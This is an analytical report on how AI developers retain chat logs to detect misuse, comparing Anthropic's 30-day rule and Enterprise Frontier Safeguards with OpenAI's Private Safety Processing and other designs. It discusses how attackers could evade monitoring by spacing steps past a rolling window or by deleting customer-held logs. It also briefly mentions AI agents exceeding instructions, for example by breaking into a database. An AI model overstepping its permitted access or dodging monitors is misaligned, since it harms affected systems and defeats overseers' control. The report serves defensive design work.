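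Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, which took effect in October 2025, sets stricter limits on collection. A company may collect only the data reasonably necessary to provide a product or service the consumer asked for. It may collect or process sensitive data, such as health information, only when strictly necessary for that service. Unless one of the act's exceptions for security and some research applied, a developer would have to argue that studying a user's chat about an illness years after the conversation was part of the service the user requested.

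## Can the safety value be had without the developer holding readable conversations?

Most objections to keeping logs depend on the developer holding text it can read. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI argued over whether a developer needs to hold such text, at least for business customers. Anthropic said in June that it had to store conversations with its most capable models. By September it had agreed that many customers could store the text themselves.

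### The 30-day rule

Anthropic introduced the rule on 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but only Fable 5 is on general sale, and it has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The rule also covers later models of similar ability. It affected only organisations with zero data retention, because Anthropic already stored everyone else's conversations.

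Anthropic's reason for requiring logs was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. OpenAI agreed that this is a problem, and its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either question could come from a student, but together they may suggest an attack.

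Under the rule, nobody at Anthropic could read the text by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation through a controlled route, for example after an automated system had flagged it, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the text after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required Anthropic to keep it. Eligible organisations could also add their own encryption keys.

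These limits reduce the risk from curious employees, and 30 days is short compared with the retention periods for consumer chats. But the limits offer much less protection against a court order, and customers had to rely on Anthropic to follow its own procedures.

### Customers who said no

The objections were strongest among companies that used Claude through Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that offers several developers' models. With earlier models, customers' text had stayed inside AWS. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), customers who wanted the new models had to let AWS send their prompts and the replies to Anthropic. Some healthcare organisations had signed the contract with AWS that US law requires before they share patients' data, but had no such contract with Anthropic. Chris Farris, a cloud security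 researcher, also warned European companies that US authorities could demand text held by Anthropic, although Amazon is also a US company.

Nobody has published a count of the customers who declined. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an anonymous adviser who described an "almost allergic reaction" among companies and said the industry had "totally rejected" the rule, which is probably an exaggeration. Anthropic says the businesses it worked with generally understood the value of retention, but many, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to accept.

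Anthropic had expected some of this. In a risk report published in August, it wrote that the rule would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not adopt it, but was essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. Because the company expected to lose business, safety is less likely to have been a pretext for collecting data.

A strict rule can also reduce what a developer sees. Forlini reports that companies worried about their data are looking at open models, which they can run on equipment they control. A company that switches completely sends the original developer no conversations to check. However, open models take more expertise to run and may be less capable.

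### The reversal

On 19 August, about a week after the risk report, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a way to look for patterns across requests without letting its staff read them. The next day, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, appeared to confirm that Anthropic was building something similar, according to The Stack. Anthropic announced it on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had developed with more than 100 customers.

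EFS was not ready, so Anthropic let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention in the meantime. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this arrangement to a customer's internal business applications, with some exceptions for products built on Claude, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement. On Bedrock it lasts until 31 December 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

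Under the interim arrangement, some customers could use the models for several months without anyone storing their text for later comparison, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that retention was essential. Anthropic could reply that its real-time classifiers still checked every request and that a large bank is unlikely to attack anyone. But someone could steal the bank's API key, and Anthropic had given stolen credentials as one reason for retention. To judge the rule, an outsider would need figures on how much more misuse each company catches by comparing requests, and neither company's announcement includes them.

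Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that EFS had entered public beta by 24 November. It was available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's still to come. Business customers outside the programme remained under the 30-day rule. OpenAI had planned to begin its rollout and publish a technical white paper in September, but it is unclear whether it kept to that schedule.

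### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

EFS is a form of customer-held storage, an arrangement in which logs used for safety monitoring sit in storage the customer controls. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describe the process:

1. A customer sends a request to Claude, and Anthropic's usual classifiers check it in real time.
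2. The prompt and reply go into the customer's own cloud account. The customer holds the encryption keys and decides who else may open the files. Anthropic and the cloud company keep no copy after the transfer.
3. Automated software reads a "rolling window" of recent traffic, comparing sessions and accounts. It looks for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for stolen credentials. It can also pick up an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, for example by breaking into a database.
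4. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or replies.
5. The customer's security staff collect the case and investigate it using the text in their own storage.

On Bedrock and in Google's managed service, the cloud company, not Anthropic, runs the monitoring. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay for the storage and need people to handle the alerts. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a company using EFS may not have all three protections.

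Anthropic's announcement does not give the length of the rolling window. The length matters for privacy, and also for security, because an attacker who spaced steps further apart than the window might escape notice.

### How OpenAI's design differs

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes two ways to store conversations. They can stay on the customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI can store them in encrypted form while the customer controls the keys and OpenAI's staff have no copy of them.

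Automated systems then examine related interactions. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the category and severity of the suspected activity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer investigates using its own records and may show OpenAI some of the text to appeal. OpenAI's existing exception for images of possible child sexual abuse still applies.

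A classifier can't analyze encrypted text until something decrypts it, so some software has to read the text even if no person does. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, discusses two technologies that could make this safer. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner cannot inspect. Remote attestation lets the processor prove which program it is running, so that a customer's system can release the decryption key only to an approved program.

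Even then, customers have to trust the approved program. Developers must update a misuse detector often because attackers change their methods. A faulty or malicious update could release more information than it should. Tetali lists software updates among the open problems, along with appeals and incidents. OpenAI's preview doesn't specify whether Private Safety Processing uses either technology.

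### What if the customer is the wrongdoer?

Both designs work best when the customer wants to stop the wrongdoer. A bank, for example, has strong reasons to act on an alert about a stolen key, a dishonest employee or an agent that has started attacking other systems, and it knows better than Anthropic what its staff should be doing.

A criminal group that has set up a company to buy access has no such reason. It would receive the alert, ignore it and perhaps change its methods. The real-time classifiers would still apply, and Anthropic checks eligibility before it admits a customer. Anthropic has also kept classifier results from zero-data-retention customers in the past, so it could still have some information about what they do. But as Anthropic describes EFS, flags go directly to the customer, which doesn't help when the customer is the one misusing the model.

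OpenAI's design handles this better because OpenAI receives its own signal, but it would still struggle to tell whether the signal was correct. Suppose 10 of its 10,000 customers are criminals, and the software flags 9 of them along with 1% of the honest customers. Only 8% of the roughly 109 flagged accounts would belong to criminals. A reviewer who could read the text might clear most of the honest customers in a few minutes. Without the text, OpenAI has to ask each flagged customer for an explanation, which the criminals will have prepared in advance.

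Customer-held storage also makes it hard to analyze attacks that pass through several customers' accounts. The French-speaking hacktivist in Anthropic's threat report rotated between stolen keys, so each victim's storage would have held only a fragment of the campaign. Someone would have to combine signals from all of them, and only the developer or a cloud company could do that.

The customer could also delete the record. The Stack reports that customers store the text under their own retention policies. Amazon's storage service has a write-once setting that prevents anyone from deleting a file for a fixed period, and Trend Micro recommends it for logs of Bedrock requests. However, a customer that holds the encryption key can still make the file unreadable by destroying the key.

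A developer could at least detect tampering by keeping a cryptographic fingerprint of each conversation, a short code calculated from the text and a random number. The code does not reveal the text, but any change to the text would produce a different code. A million fingerprints, at 32 bytes each, take up 32 megabytes. If an investigator later asked a customer for a conversation, the fingerprint would show whether the customer had supplied the original, but it could not recover a conversation the customer had destroyed.

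### Where the risk goes

Both designs mostly move the stored text rather than eliminate it. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argued of OpenAI's system that detecting behaviour over time requires retaining some information, and that zero data retention moves the work of investigation elsewhere without removing it (CBINEWS, *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). Popular AI's *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (2026) similarly distinguished where a compulsory copy is stored from whether one is required at all.

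Whether storing conversations in the customer's own cloud helps depends on what records the customer kept before. A bank that already recorded its employees' conversations with Claude loses nothing by storing them there, and it avoids a second copy at Anthropic. A law firm that had chosen zero data retention so that no record would exist now has one, which an opponent could request in a lawsuit.

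Storing logs with customers instead of the developer also changes how large a breach can be. Suppose a developer stores the logs of 1,000 companies together, and each year there is a 2% chance that a thief takes them all. The average loss is 20 companies' logs a year, but the actual loss is none in most years and all 1,000 in a year with a theft. If each company keeps its own logs and independently faces the same 2% chance, the average is still 20, but the number in a given year will usually be between about 11 and 29. Customer-held storage therefore prevents the largest breaches even if the average company's security is no better than the developer's. If the average company's security is worse, which seems likely for many small firms, the average loss rises.

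According to AWS's *Data retention*, by October the text retained from Bedrock stayed inside AWS, which did the human review that Anthropic required and shared no text with Anthropic. This addressed the objection that text was leaving AWS, but AWS employees might still read it.

When customers hold the conversations instead of the developer, the developer's research suffers most. Anthropic cannot use EFS data to train models or classifiers, so it cannot train its monitoring software directly on the attacks that software misses. If Claude does something strange on a customer's system, Anthropic needs the customer's permission to read the model's reasoning. In July 2026, Anthropic was able to search its own test transcripts within days, but a similar search of customer-held logs would require thousands of companies to have kept them and be willing to help.

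### Consumers did not get the same choice

Neither system covers people with personal accounts. Axios reports that OpenAI built Private Safety Processing for eligible enterprise and API customers, and that settings for its Free, Plus, Go and Pro users stayed the same. The June rule did not affect Claude's Free, Pro and Max users because Anthropic already kept their conversations, and EFS did not cover them either. The developers' own storage therefore still holds the conversations of the people most likely to discuss an illness or a divorce with a chatbot.

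Some of this difference has practical causes. A company's security team can investigate an employee, but when an individual user asks for help with a weapon, the only person who would receive the alert is the suspect. A consumer version would therefore have to send its signals to the developer, as OpenAI's does. Most people also have no cloud account of their own, and someone who lost their encryption key would lose their chat history.

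But these reasons are only part of the explanation. OpenAI's second option, in which it stores text that it has no key to read, does not require the customer to own any infrastructure, since a phone could hold the key. Bargaining power probably matters too. Anthropic consulted security chiefs from the largest US banks, and individual users have nobody comparable to negotiate for them.

### Short windows and longer storage for flagged conversations

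A developer that keeps readable conversations can still reduce how much it keeps. The most common method is tiered retention, in which the developer deletes most conversations soon and keeps flagged ones longer.

Suppose a service has a million conversations a day and its classifiers flag one in a thousand. If the developer keeps everything for 30 days and flagged conversations for two years, it will hold about 30.7 million conversations at any time. If it kept everything for two years, it would hold 730 million. Tiered retention therefore reduces the archive by 96%, but the archive still includes a concentrated collection of the conversations most likely to embarrass or incriminate someone.

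A developer can go further and store only what its classifiers flag. AWS does this on Bedrock for most of OpenAI's models, keeping flagged traffic for up to 30 days, but it keeps all traffic for Fable 5 and 5.1. In the example, storing only flagged conversations for 30 days would leave an archive of 30,000. However, if each part of an attack looks harmless, the classifiers may flag none of them, and the developer will have no stored parts to compare. Anthropic introduced its rule to close this gap.

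Both versions also depend on the flagging, which can fail, as it did on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

### Freezing deletion after an incident

A developer can also delete conversations on a fixed schedule but stop the deletion when it suspects an incident. This keeps evidence that would otherwise be deleted, without storing everyone's text for years in case an incident occurs.

The freeze has to come before the relevant log expires. Suppose that half of all incidents come to light within 60 days, half of the rest within the next 60, and so on. If W is the retention period in days, then:

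share of incidents discovered in time = 1 − (1/2)^(W/60)

A 30-day period would be long enough for 29% of incidents, a 90-day period for 65% and a 180-day period for 88%. The 60-day figure is only an assumption, but two of Anthropic's incidents came to light about three and seven months after they happened, so under a 30-day policy a freeze would have come too late for both.

The scope of a freeze matters as much as its timing. If an agent has attacked a company, the developer can freeze the logs of the accounts involved, and perhaps those of other accounts that used the same tool that week. The 2025 court order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats was a much broader freeze. A sensible policy would require someone to name the suspected incident and the accounts covered, and the freeze would end on a set date unless a second person renewed it.

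Having customers store the logs complicates this too. The developer may be the first to suspect a fault in its model, but it has to ask each customer to stop deleting logs.

### What cockpit voice recorders suggest

Airlines have used fixed windows and freezes for decades. A cockpit voice recorder stores what the pilots say and continually records over the oldest part. Early models kept 30 minutes and later ones two hours. Pilots accepted microphones at work partly because the recordings are soon overwritten and the law restricts their use.

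In the United States, an airline must keep the cockpit recording for at least 60 days after a serious accident, and longer if investigators ask. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, publishes a transcript of the relevant parts but may not release the audio. The aviation regulator does not use the recording to fine pilots or take away their licences. In a lawsuit, a party can obtain the audio only if a judge examines it in private and decides that the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial.

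The weak point of cockpit voice recorders has been how little audio they keep. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet nearly landed on a taxiway in San Francisco where four other airliners were waiting. The aircraft flew again before anyone secured the recorder, and the new flight recorded over the audio. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The plane landed safely, but nobody switched off the recorder in time, and investigators lost that recording too. A US law passed later that year requires airlines to move to 25-hour recorders.

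Regulators lengthened the retention period for cockpit recordings because investigators kept finding that specific recordings they needed were gone. The new period is 50 times the original, but it is still just over a day, and no one proposed keeping every cockpit conversation in case it became useful. AI developers could likewise set their retention periods based on how often investigators look for a conversation that has already been deleted.

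The legal protection for cockpit recordings is harder for a developer to copy. A developer can promise not to use safety logs for advertising or training, but only legislators can stop litigants from asking for them. Under a similar rule, the news organisations that sought ChatGPT logs from OpenAI would first have had to show that less revealing evidence was inadequate, though the rule would not protect the logs from theft.

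The comparison with cockpit recorders also has limits. A crash is obvious, but harm from an AI system may go unnoticed for months, so a retention period that suits aviation could be far too short for AI. Cockpit recorders capture a few professionals at work, whereas chat logs cover hundreds of millions of people, many of them at home and talking about someone else.

### Sealed logs and outside approval

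If incidents come to light late, a developer might want to keep logs for a year or more without being able to read them whenever it likes. It could encrypt them and give the key to outsiders, who would release it only for an approved investigation.

No single outsider has to be trusted with the whole key. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret among several people so that any three of five, for example, can recover it. Suppose the key is the number 7. The developer picks a curve that has a height of 7 at x = 0, such as:

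y = x² + 2x + 7

It gives the five holders one point each: (1, 10), (2, 15), (3, 22), (4, 31) and (5, 42). It then destroys the original key. Any three points determine the curve, and so the key. Two points don't reveal the key, because for every possible key there is a curve of this type that passes through both. Real systems use very large numbers and a different kind of arithmetic, but the principle is the same.

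If each of the five holders has a 5% chance of giving up a share improperly, and they act independently, the chance that three or more do so is about 0.1%. If each also has a 5% chance of mislaying a share, the chance of losing the logs because three or more do so is the same. Both figures assume independence, which is doubtful because one court could order all five to cooperate. Choosing holders in different countries and with different interests, such as a university, a privacy group and a government safety institute, would help.

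A separate key for each account would let the holders open one suspect's logs and leave the rest sealed. This suits incident forensics, where the investigator usually knows which account to examine. It works much less well for finding something unknown. When Anthropic discovered that its contractor filters had been off, it had to search every conversation from the period. The holders could approve a program for such a search that releases only the conversations it flags, but they would need the expertise to inspect the program, and the process could take weeks, which is too slow for detecting an attack in progress.

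Privacy law would also generally treat a sealed archive of conversations as personal data for as long as someone could unlock it, so the developer would need a defined purpose and a deletion date.

### Deleting by destroying keys

Large companies keep copies of data in backups and on many machines, so it is hard to be sure they have deleted every copy. If a developer encrypts each month's logs with a separate key, it can destroy that key at the end of the retention period and make every encrypted copy unreadable at once. In a sealed archive, where the key is split among several holders, enough of them could destroy their shares that the remaining shares could not rebuild the key.

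Destroying the key to encrypted logs makes a deletion date more credible but doesn't preserve any safety value after that date. It fails if someone has kept a copy of the key or the decrypted text, or if a thief keeps the encrypted files until the encryption becomes breakable. And a company that destroys a key after a lawsuit begins may be destroying evidence, just as if it had erased the files.

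Developers can combine these designs. For example, a developer could keep everything for 30 days, seal a small sample and the flagged conversations for a year, freeze the logs of particular accounts when it suspects an incident, and destroy the keys on a published date. The table shows what each design alone does for the three safety uses and what exposure remains.

| Design | Detecting misuse | Incident forensics | Research on ordinary use | Exposure |
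|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | Within single requests | Very little, unless the customer keeps its own logs | None | Lowest |
| Developer keeps all text for 30 days | Across requests and accounts | If the incident comes to light within 30 days | Recent conversations, if the terms allow it | A month of text, within reach of courts, thieves and some staff |
| Customer-held storage | Across requests; weaker if the customer is the wrongdoer | If the customer kept the text and cooperates | Only with customers' permission | Low at the developer; moves to customers |
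| 30 days for all text, longer for flagged text | Across requests and accounts | Longer for flagged cases; 30 days for the rest | Recent conversations, plus a biased older set | Slightly more than 30 days alone, with the most sensitive text kept longest |
| Freeze after a suspected incident | No improvement | Good, if the freeze comes before deletion | None | Low for a few accounts; high if it covers everyone |
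| Sealed logs with outside approval | Too slow for attacks in progress | Good for known accounts, even after a year or more | Possible with approved software | Low for theft and snooping; courts may still order the logs opened |
| Destroying keys on a fixed date | Unaffected until that date | None afterwards | None afterwards | Ends on that date, unless someone has kept a key or a readable copy |
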